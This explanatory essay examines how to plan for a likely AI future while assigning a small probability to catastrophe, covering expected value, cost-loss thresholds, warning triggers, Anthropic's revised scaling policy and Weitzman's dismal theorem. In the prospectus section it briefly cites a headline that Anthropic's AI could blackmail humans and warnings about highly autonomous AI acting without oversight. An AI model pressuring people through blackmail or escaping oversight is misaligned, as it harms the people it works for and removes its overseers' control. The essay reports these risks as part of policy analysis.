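# Planning for the most likely AI future while giving catastrophe a small probability

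## The most likely future, the average future and the worst future

Many people who forecast the future of artificial intelligence think it will most likely develop without a disaster, but they give a small probability to one that kills a large part of humanity. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050 at 2%. "Catastrophe" here means that more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The other 98% includes outcomes with smaller disasters as well as futures without a disaster.

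Suppose a forecaster accepts that 2% and then plans as if the catastrophe will not happen. She pays into a pension, signs a ten-year lease and advises her government on the assumption that AI will be useful, disruptive and survivable. A colleague argues that if the 2% means anything, it ought to change something she does, and that otherwise she might as well have said zero. She answers that 98% is a lot, and that planning means preparing for the expected trajectory.

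### Two meanings of "expected"

Her answer depends on the word "expected", which is ambiguous. In ordinary speech it means most likely, but in statistics it means the average of all outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For many everyday quantities the two are close enough that the difference doesn't matter. They diverge when one end of the range of outcomes (a "tail") is improbable but extreme.

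Take a venture with a 95% chance of gaining 3 and a 5% chance of losing 100. The most likely result is +3. The average is

0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × (−100) = 2.85 − 5 = −2.15.

An honest adviser could say that she expects a gain of 3, meaning the most likely result, or a loss of 2.15, meaning the average. The worst result is a loss of 100. The average is a tool for comparing choices, although no single venture can produce it. It is easiest to defend when the venture repeats, since a hundred such ventures would lose about 215 in total.

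If we use the forecaster's 2% instead of 5%, the average becomes +0.94. With 2% and a loss of 200, it falls to −1.06. So we can conclude very little from "it's only 2%" until we know how large the loss is.

Central banks face a mild form of this problem. In August 2024 the Bank of England's most likely path had inflation at 1.7% in two years and 1.5% in three, below its 2% target. The Bank thought inflation was more likely to be above this path than below it, so its average projection was higher, at 2.0% and 1.8%, which put inflation on target in two years (MNI, *Skew in the forecasts the most surprising part of today's communication*, 2024). The gap was wider in November 2010, when the two-year figures were 1.45% for the most likely path and 1.85% for the average. Most of the discussion was about the lower figure, according to ForexLive's *Mean Projection Shows CPI At 1.85% 2yrs Ahead; 1.96%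 3yrs Ahead*, and the Bank left policy on hold. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's methods in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024) and concluded that a central forecast by itself gives no clear rationale for a policy decision.

The most likely and the average outcomes for inflation differ by a few tenths of a percentage point. For AI, a small probability of a mass-casualty event could make the difference between the two larger than everything that could be gained or lost in the most likely future.

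The most likely future can still be unlikely. If a path consists of ten steps, each with a 90% chance given the steps before it, the whole path has about a 35% chance, even though it may be more likely than any other path.

### What the 2% measures

The 2% measures how confident the forecaster is that the catastrophe will happen by 2050. It cannot be a frequency, because there are no past transitions to advanced AI in which to count disasters. Whatever she does about the risk, saying 2% means she is as confident of the catastrophe as she would be of drawing a red ball, without looking, from an urn of 100 balls in which two are red.

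The usual way to check whether a forecaster's probabilities deserve trust is to measure calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If she is well calibrated, about 10% of the events to which she gives a 10% probability will happen. Checking this takes many forecasts with known results, because a single forecast provides very little evidence. If no catastrophe happens by 2050, someone who gave it a 2% chance will have given the actual outcome 98%, and someone who gave it 10% will have given the actual outcome 90%. That result would favour the first forecaster by a ratio of only about 1.09 to 1.

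If the forecaster rounded 2% down to zero, no later evidence could raise her estimate. This follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. In its simplest form, the odds before the evidence are multiplied by how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The forecaster starts at odds of 2 to 98. If she then learns something ten times as probable in a world heading for catastrophe as in a world that is not, her odds become 20 to 98, a probability of about 17%. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise it to about 67%. If she had started at zero, she would still be at zero after multiplying by ten each time. Similarly, no evidence could lower her estimate if she had started at 100%.

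The statistician Dennis Lindley used the name Cromwell's rule for the advice to assign a probability of 0 or 1 only to statements that are logically false or true. The name comes from a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. As an example, Lindley suggested leaving a small probability, perhaps one in a million, that the moon is made of green cheese, because someone who ruled it out completely would be unmoved even if astronauts returned with samples of the cheese.

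As the green cheese example also shows, Cromwell's rule excludes only a probability of zero, so one in a million satisfies it just as well as 2% does. The tenfold evidence above would only raise one in a million to one in a hundred thousand. When researchers at the AI company Anthropic warned in September 2026 that AI could kill everyone, Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, described them as acknowledging a "non-zero chance". Taken literally, that phrase covers any probability above zero, however small.

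### Forecasts, scenarios and decisions

A forecast attaches a probability to a defined event. A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could go, which planners use to test their plans, and its author need not think it probable. Adding detail to a scenario makes it less likely, because each added detail could turn out to be wrong. The best-known scenario in this field is *AI 2027*, a detailed story of very fast AI development published in April 2025. Its co-author Eli Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working a future out in detail produces specific hypotheses, which are worth having even when a particular one is unlikely.

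Many readers took the story for a forecast anyway. While the team was writing, the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for the "intelligence explosion" (a rapid, self-reinforcing acceleration of AI progress) from 2027 to 2028. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the team kept the story at 2027 because that was still his modal year and because changing it would have been annoying. The modal year is the year a forecaster thinks most likely, while the median is the date by which he gives the event a 50% chance. A modal year might have only 15% of the probability, leaving 85% for all the others.

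Newspapers later reported that the authors had pushed back their prediction. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project complained that several of the articles had compared the old modal year with newer medians. Kokotajlo's median did move from 2028 to the end of 2030, but measuring from the modal year, 2027, made the delay look about a year longer.

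A forecast can also be accurate but useless to the person who has to decide. Tim Harford, writing in the *Financial Times* in September 2026, retells a story from the scenario planner Kees van der Heijden about a large maker of mainframe computers. Its planners had carefully forecast world demand for computing power, and their number might have been perfect. But they had not thought seriously about whether that power would sit in mainframes, which their company sold, or in laptops and game consoles.

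The Bank of England now publishes both a baseline projection and scenarios, and labels them as such. The central projection in its February *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) is the baseline, which describes the case in which neither of two named risks materialises to a meaningful degree. The scenarios help the Bank's committee consider how different policy responses would perform. The forecaster's position is roughly the same, except that she has published only the baseline.

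Beliefs and decisions come apart too. A decision depends on the available options and on what each outcome is worth, so the probability alone cannot fix it. Pensions are the example the public has seized on. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) asked whether it still makes sense to pay into one. Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?* summarises what six AI safety researchers told Business Insider about their own money:

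- Roman Yampolskiy gives human extinction 99.9% over the next century unless humanity changes course, and still saves. His reason, quoted in Dagens PS's *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen*, is that in the remaining 0.1% he would prefer not to be poor.
- Adam Gleave gives a catastrophe or extinction 15% over several decades. He saves more than before, because he thinks AI may take away his ability to earn.
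- Zvi Mowshowitz is at roughly 70% within his lifetime and goes on planning for retirement, partly for peace of mind.
- Nate Soares puts extinction within ten years at better than even. He has added nothing to his retirement account in a decade, as Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, also reports.

Nobody could guess how much people save for retirement from the probability they give to catastrophe. Some of the variation in savings arises because their forecasts cover different periods, since a century leaves time to retire and ten years may not. Retirement savings are also worthless if everybody is dead, so a saver can reasonably plan for the futures in which she is alive to spend them. A government deciding whether to require safety tests is in a different position, because its choice may change the probability of catastrophe.

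So the colleague cannot show that the forecaster's 2% is meaningless by pointing to her pension. It would be better to ask her which decisions she would make differently if the number were zero, including what she monitors and what she would pay to reduce the risk. If she can't name any, he has a good case.

### Thresholds and dates

He should also ask exactly what the 2% refers to. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that many expert predictions were too vague to hold the expert to account. His remedy, as Harford describes it, was to tie each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Waiting is a poor way to test a forecast of extinction, but the forecast still needs a measure and a deadline, because two probabilities cannot be compared without them.

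The estimated probability of an AI disaster can change by a factor of thirty depending on how "disaster" is defined. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, an expert panel gave a 62% chance to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a 2% chance to one that kills a tenth of humanity by then. A newspaper could correctly report either that these experts think an AI disaster is more likely than not or that they think one is very improbable.

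Estimates of "catastrophic" risk depend on how each study defines catastrophe. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if organisations and governments carry on as they are. A catastrophe in that study could be a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or the collapse of democratic norms. The LEAP experts' figure for 2030 is 0.3%, but their threshold is the death of a tenth of humanity, some 800 million people. The MIT threshold is much closer to the one in the panel's 62% question than to the one in its 2% question.

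In a 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists gave a 20% chance that AI or some other cause would kill a tenth of humanity within a short period by 2100, and a 6% chance of human extinction by then. Superforecasters, generalists with a proven record on questions that resolve within a few years, gave 9% and 1%. The two groups differed by a factor of about two on the first question and six on the second, so the size of their disagreement depended on how severe an outcome they were forecasting. Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that his team had spent probably six months on definitions.

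Public debate about AI catastrophe mostly leaves the outcome undefined. People quote their p(doom), an informal name for the probability they give to AI causing extinction or something comparable. Scribner points out that some of them mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Scribner's article gives the estimate of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as a 10% to 25% chance of "a catastrophic outcome", while the Forecasting Research Institute gives it as a 25% chance of human extinction.

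The date attached to a probability gets lost just as easily. The LEAP experts' estimate is 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, so the same forecast gives very different figures depending on the date. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10% "within the next decade". *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes him correctly but a few lines later restates the claim as 10% by 2030. If the risk were spread evenly over the decade, a 10% chance over ten years would mean a little over 4% by the end of 2030.

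People who disagree sharply about AI risk this century can disagree much less about a longer period. Karger's institute brought together a group of people worried about AI, who put the risk by 2100 at 25%, and a group of sceptics, who put it at 0.1%. Their estimates for the next thousand years, which covered a somewhat broader set of disasters, were 40% and 30%, so much of their disagreement seems to have been about timing.

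Some estimates are also conditional. The median LEAP expert gives the 2050 catastrophe a 1% chance if AI progress is slow and a 5% chance if it is rapid. Quoting the 5% without that condition overstates the panel's overall estimate by more than a factor of two.

### Four views

Even when the forecaster's 2% estimate has a threshold, a date and no hidden condition, people disagree about what she should do with it.

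One view is that a planner should follow the most likely path and insure against the rest, buying protection where it costs little compared with the loss it prevents. Another is that she should base her decision on the catastrophe, because a loss that large and permanent outweighs its small probability. A third is that the probability estimate is too unreliable to guide policy. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that no validated model or method supports such estimates. The fourth is that she should plan with scenarios and look for choices that work in several futures, whether or not she can say how probable each one is.

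## The view that one can follow the likely path and insure against the rest

The forecaster can answer her colleague by going through her decisions one at a time. She keeps paying into her pension because a 2% chance of catastrophe is too small to justify giving it up. But it is large enough that she wants her government to pay for safety tests of new AI models, which she would call a waste of money if she put the risk at zero.

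### One belief, several thresholds

Her answer relies on the cost-loss rule, which is familiar from weather forecasting as a way to decide when a warning is worth acting on. Suppose a disaster has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*. A protective measure costs *C*, whether or not the disaster comes, and removes a share *r* of the loss. Without the measure, the average loss is *pL*. With it, she pays *C* and still faces an average loss of *p*(1 − *r*)*L*. The measure is worth buying when

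*C* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L* < *pL*,

which simplifies to

*C* < *p* × *rL*.

She should protect herself when the probability times the avoidable loss exceeds the cost of protection. Dividing both sides by *rL* gives the probability above which the measure is worth taking, *C*/(*rL*). Each measure has its own threshold, which she can calculate before estimating how probable the disaster is.

In an invented example, a planner gives a 1% chance to a catastrophe that would cause a loss of 100. Monitoring AI systems costs 0.1 and removes 30% of the loss, so its expected benefit is 0.01 × 30 = 0.3, three times its cost. Halting AI development costs 20 and removes 90% of the loss, so its expected benefit is 0.01 × 90 = 0.9, far less than its cost. Monitoring is worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe is above about 0.33%, while halting is worth it only above about 22%.

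At 2% the benefits double to 0.6 and 1.8, and she makes the same choices. Someone who puts the risk at 20% should make them too. Two people can therefore differ by a factor of twenty about the risk and still agree on what to do, though someone who put it at zero would cancel the monitoring. This is a good reply to the colleague, who assumed that her largest decisions would reflect the 2% if she believed it.

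Precautions that require little sacrifice also make more demanding ones harder to justify. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100, monitoring that removes 30% of it leaves 70. A halt that removes 90% of the remainder would prevent a further loss of 63, and it is worthwhile only if the probability of catastrophe is above about 32%.

The result depends heavily on setting the loss at 100. If the loss were 2,500, the halt's benefit at a probability of 1% would be 22.5, which is more than its cost. People who think the catastrophe should govern the decision believe the true loss is at least that large relative to the costs. The share of risk each safeguard removes is also uncertain, since it is much harder to estimate for AI than for a flood wall.

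### Insurance, options and triggers

Ordinary insurance pays money after a loss, which is little use if the loss is large enough. Anthropic warned in its 2026 IPO prospectus that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Insuring against a catastrophe therefore has to mean making it less likely or easier to survive. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote a Harvard study of AI-enabled terrorism, describes AI risk management this way in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*.

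Some of these measures don't hinder AI development at all. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, for example, recommends that governments screen orders for synthetic genes and run early-warning systems for new outbreaks. Both would also help against a natural pandemic.

Other measures keep an option open. In the same proposals, Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm. Even if it has not yet blocked a model, a government with that power and trained inspectors can do so later without first passing a law.

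An option needs a rule for when to use it, usually a trigger such as "continue until X is observed, then stop." A trigger can make a later halt worthwhile even when halting today is not. If the probability of catastrophe is the same 1%, and a warning sign appears in 80% of the worlds heading for catastrophe and 2% of the others, the sign will appear about 2.8% of the time. When it does, the probability of catastrophe rises from 1% to about 29%, which is above the 22% threshold for a halt.

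The following variations show that the plan works only as well as the sign does. Each figure is an average over all the worlds, including those in which the sign never appears.

| Plan | Cost of halting | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Halt today | 20 | 0.90 |
| Halt on the sign, with 2% false alarms | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Halt on the sign, with 5% false alarms | 1.15 | 0.72 |
| Halt on the sign, with 2% false alarms, but so late that halting removes only half the loss | 0.56 | 0.40 |

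Only the plan with 2% false alarms and an early warning sign is worth its cost. All the plans also assume that the people in charge will stop when the sign appears.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

AI companies have tried something very like this. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 as a set of "if-then" commitments, as it explained when announcing the third version (Anthropic, 2026). If a model passed certain capability levels, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, the company would introduce stricter safeguards. It grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and left the later levels largely undefined. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company also committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching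 the next level.

The less demanding part of the plan worked fairly well. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which include programs that detect and block content about chemical and biological weapons. It says it did so at reasonable cost. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) says he believes the company would not have made its models as hard to misuse without something very like its scaling policy, but he is unsure whether the result was worth all the effort. Karnofsky helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic in 2025 and led the work on the new version, though he writes in his own name.

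On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause. Firstpost reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, sets out what the whole industry should do to keep the risk low, and adds that the company cannot commit to doing it alone. The remaining commitments to delay apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's research staff or sharply accelerate AI progress:

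- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may resume earlier if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay as needed to match their safety.
- In other cases it would "strongly consider" pausing, but it promises nothing.

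The original pledge was weaker than many readers thought. Karnofsky points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments. When METR, an organisation that tests AI models, introduced such policies in 2023, it suggested letting a developer continue if others were pressing ahead dangerously, provided the developer told its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

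Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic has replaced hard commitments with arguments that it finds reasonable itself. This is a serious objection to a plan with triggers, because a planner who can reconsider the costs when the trigger fires has only predicted that she will stop, which is weaker than arranging to stop.

Karnofsky replies that a commitment made years ahead may turn out to be wrong and force a company into actions that do little for safety. He wants the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain", which is close to the cost-loss rule. He has a point about badly chosen commitments, but the person applying his standard works for the company that would bear the pain, and an outsider can't easily check the calculation.

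### Where the view fails

Anthropic's experience with its policy shows how hard it is to tell whether a trigger has been met. The company expected to know when a model had crossed a threshold, but instead found a "zone of ambiguity" in which models had clearly approached a threshold and nobody could say whether they had passed it. Anthropic gives the example of biology, where its models pass most of the quick tests. It can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests are too weak to show that the risk is high. The company supported a large laboratory trial to find out more. The results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

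Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that a company would cross early enough to prevent serious risk and late enough to convince governments. Some triggers are also hard to define. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A developer in this position doesn't know which row of the table it is in.

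Acting before the evidence is clear is a partial remedy. Anthropic did this when it adopted ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer rule out the risk. But acting early means more false alarms, which a developer can tolerate if the safeguard is a small burden but not if the response is to stop work for years. A disruptive response also gives people a motive to decide that the conditions for it have not been met. Karnofsky writes that while Anthropic was preparing for ASL-4, its risk assessment seemed "subject to distortive pressure".

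The view can also fail when the protective act rules out the act that suits the likely path. A company can keep building while it monitors, but some safeguards that look like insurance would require it to halt. Many people understood the later safety levels to require Anthropic to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from state-backed thieves. The company's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky sees no plausible way to achieve that protection so quickly, except by pausing development, potentially for years, or by restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the highest standard of security is "currently not possible".

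Less drastic safeguards involve a milder form of the same conflict. The Harvard Gazette reports that Casper thinks developers cannot both minimise risk and maximise legitimate usefulness, because a model that can help with harmless virology experiments can probably help with dangerous ones too.

Irreversible losses cause a different problem for a plan with triggers, which works best when small failures come first and people can learn from them. If the first serious failure is the final one, nobody will be left to learn from it. The simple cost-loss rule also ignores that a government can lift a halt next year if better evidence is reassuring, whereas nobody can undo an extinction. This gives a halt some extra value when good evidence is on its way. The extra value is smaller if the halt permanently gives up something, such as a careful developer's lead over a careless one, so the argument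 depends partly on how long the losses from a pause would last.

The view amounts to ignoring the risk if none of the forecaster's actions depend on the probability she gives catastrophe. Inaction alone does not prove this, because the rule recommends doing nothing if every available measure would cost more than it saves. But she should then be able to name the measures she rejected and the most she would have paid for each.

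### Developers who state a substantial risk and keep building

The hardest case for this view is a developer who thinks the risk is large and builds anyway. In September 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance that AI would go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance of highly positive results, as Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports. His bad outcomes include the destabilisation of society as well as threats to human existence, but 25% is still above the 22% at which a halt becomes the better choice in the invented example. To defend continuing, he has to argue that the real figures differ from the example, so that a halt would sacrifice more or achieve less.

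Anthropic mostly argues that a halt by one developer would achieve less. The halt in the example removed 90% of the loss because everybody stopped. If one developer stops and the others continue, it might remove only 10%. The halt would then prevent a loss of only 10 even if catastrophe were certain, and would itself cause a loss of 20, so no probability of catastrophe could justify it. Anthropic also argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

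Anthropic has long held that safety research needs advanced models to work on, as Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described in 2023. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, thinks the outcome depends on what people do. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he says humanity's odds are good if it acts decisively and carefully. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, he calls AI development an experiment and says Anthropic is trying to put "bumpers or guardrails" on it.

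These reasons make the position coherent but not safe, because every developer can give them. Suppose several companies all put the risk at 25%. A joint halt would save 22.5 on average and lose 20, so they would do better to stop together, but none would stop alone. Anthropic describes its situation as a collective action problem of this kind, and says the best solution is probably for third parties to oversee all the leading developers. A developer that uses this argument to justify building is therefore committed to working for joint restraint, and would undermine its justification by lobbying against regulation.

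Anthropic has accepted part of this obligation. If it justifies going ahead by comparing its risks with those that competitors pose anyway, it must report what it has done to encourage regulation. If that comparison plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic also needs approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company. In autumn 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for slower development, and OpenAI paused some of its training.

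Karnofsky is less hopeful about coordination. He doesn't think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, and he expects that a company that paused on ambiguous evidence would mostly look like it was crying wolf. But he thinks that pausing alone, to sound the alarm, might one day be Anthropic's best option. That would depend on the evidence and the politics at the time, so he would not promise it in advance.

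In the prospectus it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warns investors about the technology it is building. It says that advanced AI systems developed and operated without enough safeguards and oversight "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse or weaponise them or let them act with a high degree of autonomy. The company adds that people both inside and outside it have raised such concerns, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counts 93 pages of risk factors out of 335. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had tried drafting such a warning in September, after an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the leading companies of "gambling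 with our lives".

This is weaker evidence of what the company believes than it may seem. US law requires companies to disclose risks to investors, and Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists are common. The warning also includes no probability or date, so it commits Anthropic to little more than the view that the risk is not zero. Anthropic's more specific admission to investors is that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, which would mean its triggers had fired too late.

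David Hsu of the Wharton School objected that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety. Anthropic presents the offering as a way to reduce the risks. Either way, the company has made it more expensive to change course. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* lists agreements to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion on computing power from SpaceXAI by 2029. The SpaceXAI payments will reach about $3.1 billion a month, more than Anthropic's average monthly revenue of about $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026. If Anthropic paused training, it could use those computers to serve existing customers, but it would still have to earn enough to pay for them. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record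 IPO* reports that the sale raised a record $81.3 billion and that the shares began trading in November.

Anthropic's reasons are weakest against the objection that a developer may count only its own losses. A company can lose no more than everything it owns. Before the sale, people expected Anthropic to be worth more than $1 trillion, which is tiny compared with the loss of a tenth of humanity. If a developer counts only its own possible loss, it will calculate a much higher threshold for stopping than the public would, even if both agree on the probability of catastrophe. Amodei has said he is "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies and a few people are making these decisions. Anthropic's policy now requires it to explain in regular risk reports whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, but does not give a probability of catastrophe at which the company would stop.

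## The view that the catastrophe should govern the decision

The invented example above counted halting AI development as a loss of 20 and the catastrophe as a loss of 100. If the catastrophe is the death of a tenth of humanity, those figures make it only five times as bad as a halt, and someone who thinks the catastrophe should govern the decision would call that absurd.

Her argument is about the average outcome. Suppose the most likely path brings a gain of *g*, and a catastrophe with probability *p* brings a loss of *L*. The average is negative when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*g*. If *p* is 2%, the average is negative only if the loss is more than 49 times the gain, and if *p* is one in a million, the loss has to be about a million times the gain. For any probability above zero, a large enough loss makes the average negative.

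Zucker's *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"* applies the same reasoning to AI in general. He writes that even a modest probability of change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution should "dominate the planning calculus", because the size of such a change outweighs the other scenarios. His claim covers good changes as well as bad ones.

### How rare losses can dominate an average

Real disasters come in many sizes, and the larger ones are usually rarer. Their effect on the average depends on how quickly the probability falls as the loss grows. Suppose the smallest loss is 1, and the chance of a loss above *x* is

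P(loss > *x*) = *x*^(−*a*).

Statisticians call this a power law and call *a* the tail index. A small *a* means a heavy tail, in which very large losses are less rare.

If we divide the losses into bands of 1 to 10, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 and so on, losses in each band are ten times as large as those in the band below, and 10^*a* times as rare. So each band contributes 10^(1−*a*) times as much to the average as the band below it.

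| Tail index *a* | Contribution of each band relative to the one below | Chance of a loss above 1,000 | Share of the average from losses above 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 0.32 | 1 in 32,000 | 3% |
| 1.15 | 0.71 | 1 in 2,800 | 35% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | the average is infinite |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 1 in 32 | the average is infinite |

With an index of 1.15, about a third of the average comes from losses that occur once in 2,800 events. Someone who had seen 1,000 events would probably have seen none of these, and would think the average is much lower than it is. At an index of 1, each band of losses adds the same amount to the average, and the bands never end, so the average is infinite. Below 1, each band adds more than the one before it.

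The tail still matters even though deaths can't exceed the number of people alive, about 8 billion. *The Probability Conflation* (Taleb, Richman and colleagues, 2023) puts the tail index for pandemics and wars well below 1. If a type of disaster had a tail index of 0.5 up to that ceiling, events that killed more than 800 million people, which the LEAP experts count as catastrophes, would supply about 68% of the average death toll.

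There have been far too few AI disasters to estimate a tail index from them. So although the mathematics shows how a catastrophe could govern a decision, it can't establish that an AI catastrophe does.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that we should expect heavy tails whenever we know too little about how a system works. His example was climate change, and Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, reached what he called the dismal theorem in roughly these steps:

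1. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less. Weitzman sets today's consumption at 1 and values an extra unit at *C*^(−*η*), where *C* is future consumption and *η* measures aversion to risk. If *η* is 2, an extra unit is worth four times as much to a society that is half as rich.
2. He then works with the logarithm of consumption, *y* = ln *C*. The value of an extra unit becomes *e*^(−*ηy*), which grows exponentially as *y* falls.
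3. If *y* follows a bell curve whose spread we know, disasters become improbable so quickly that the average value of an extra future unit is finite.
4. In practice we have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, and some very wide spreads remain possible. Averaging over all the possible spreads turns the bell curve into Student's *t* distribution, whose tail falls only as a power of *y*.
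5. An exponential eventually outgrows any power. The average value of an extra unit of future consumption is therefore infinite, and a society that followed the calculation would give up any amount today to guarantee one.

More data make the tail thinner, but no finite amount of data gets rid of it.

In the last step, the value of an extra unit rises much faster than the probability density falls. If the density falls as the tenth power of *y*, for example, it drops by a factor of about 1,000 between *y* = −10 and *y* = −20, while the value of an extra unit rises by a factor of about 485 million. However, consumption at *y* = −10 is already less than 1/20,000 of today's, and everyone would have starved long before it fell that low.

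Weitzman keeps the average finite by adding a floor to consumption, below which society is dead. He derives the floor from how much people would pay to reduce the risk of civilisation ending. If they value civilisation, per head, at 100 times their consumption, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption, and an extra unit of consumption there is worth about 10,000 times what it is worth now. If they value it at 1,000 times, the figures are 0.1% and about a million times. But the average grows without limit as the value of civilisation rises, so a cost-benefit analysis can depend mostly on that value, which nobody knows.

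Weitzman calls the theorem a "generalized precautionary principle" for situations in which the possible loss has no known limit. In his model, the vaguer a tiny probability is, the more it matters, because our ignorance makes the tail heavy. This reverses a common reason for ignoring small risks, which is that their probabilities are speculative. His own climate figures, which he admitted were "unbelievably crude", gave a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming over about two centuries and a 1% chance of more than 20°C.

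### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economic modelling of climate policy, thought the theorem needed very strong assumptions. He points out in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) that a heavy tail is not enough by itself to make the average value of an extra unit of consumption infinite. In his simplified version, the probability density near zero consumption behaves like *c*^*k*, and the average is finite if *k* + 1 − *η* is above zero. With Weitzman's *η* of 2, the average is finite if *k* is 1.1 and infinite if *k* is 0.9.

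The theorem also holds only if the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus thinks this is unrealistic. It would require us to spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that might destroy humanity, even if the probability of a collision were 10^(−1,000,000). He would treat zero consumption as extremely bad, but not infinitely bad.

Weitzman had expected this objection. He wrote that anyone can remove the infinity by putting a limit on the loss, but the answer then depends on a limit we don't understand. Weitzman (2011) later told his critics he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind the approach than to its particulars. He has a good point about the calculation, but not knowing how large the loss could be is little reason to spend an unlimited amount to prevent it.

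Nordhaus's best objection is that the theorem doesn't account for policies. If we couldn't stop the worst asteroids, they shouldn't affect what we spend on asteroid defence, however terrible they are. A planner has to ask how much of the loss her action would prevent, as the cost-loss rule also requires.

He suggests testing whether a tail matters by including rarer and rarer events and watching whether the best policy changes. A building code might keep houses 100 metres from a fault line because of earthquakes that happen about once a century. If the code hardly changes when planners include the once-in-10,000-years earthquake, they can ignore the tail. If the distance keeps rising to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres without levelling off, no best policy exists.

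Nordhaus examined ancient temperature records and past economic collapses and concluded that nobody had yet found a "loaded gun" of this kind for climate change. Later work is more mixed. *Testing the dismal theorem* estimated tail indices from three widely used climate-economy models. Two gave the theorem no support, the third supported it at low discount rates, and previously published estimates gave it qualified support. AI forecasters have no comparable record to test.

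### Being right about an event and ruined by its size

A person can forecast an event correctly and still lose everything, because an event's probability is a poor guide to its size. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, describes a trader who angered his boss by predicting that the market would rise while betting that it would fall. The trader saw no contradiction, since a rise was more likely but a fall could be enormous.

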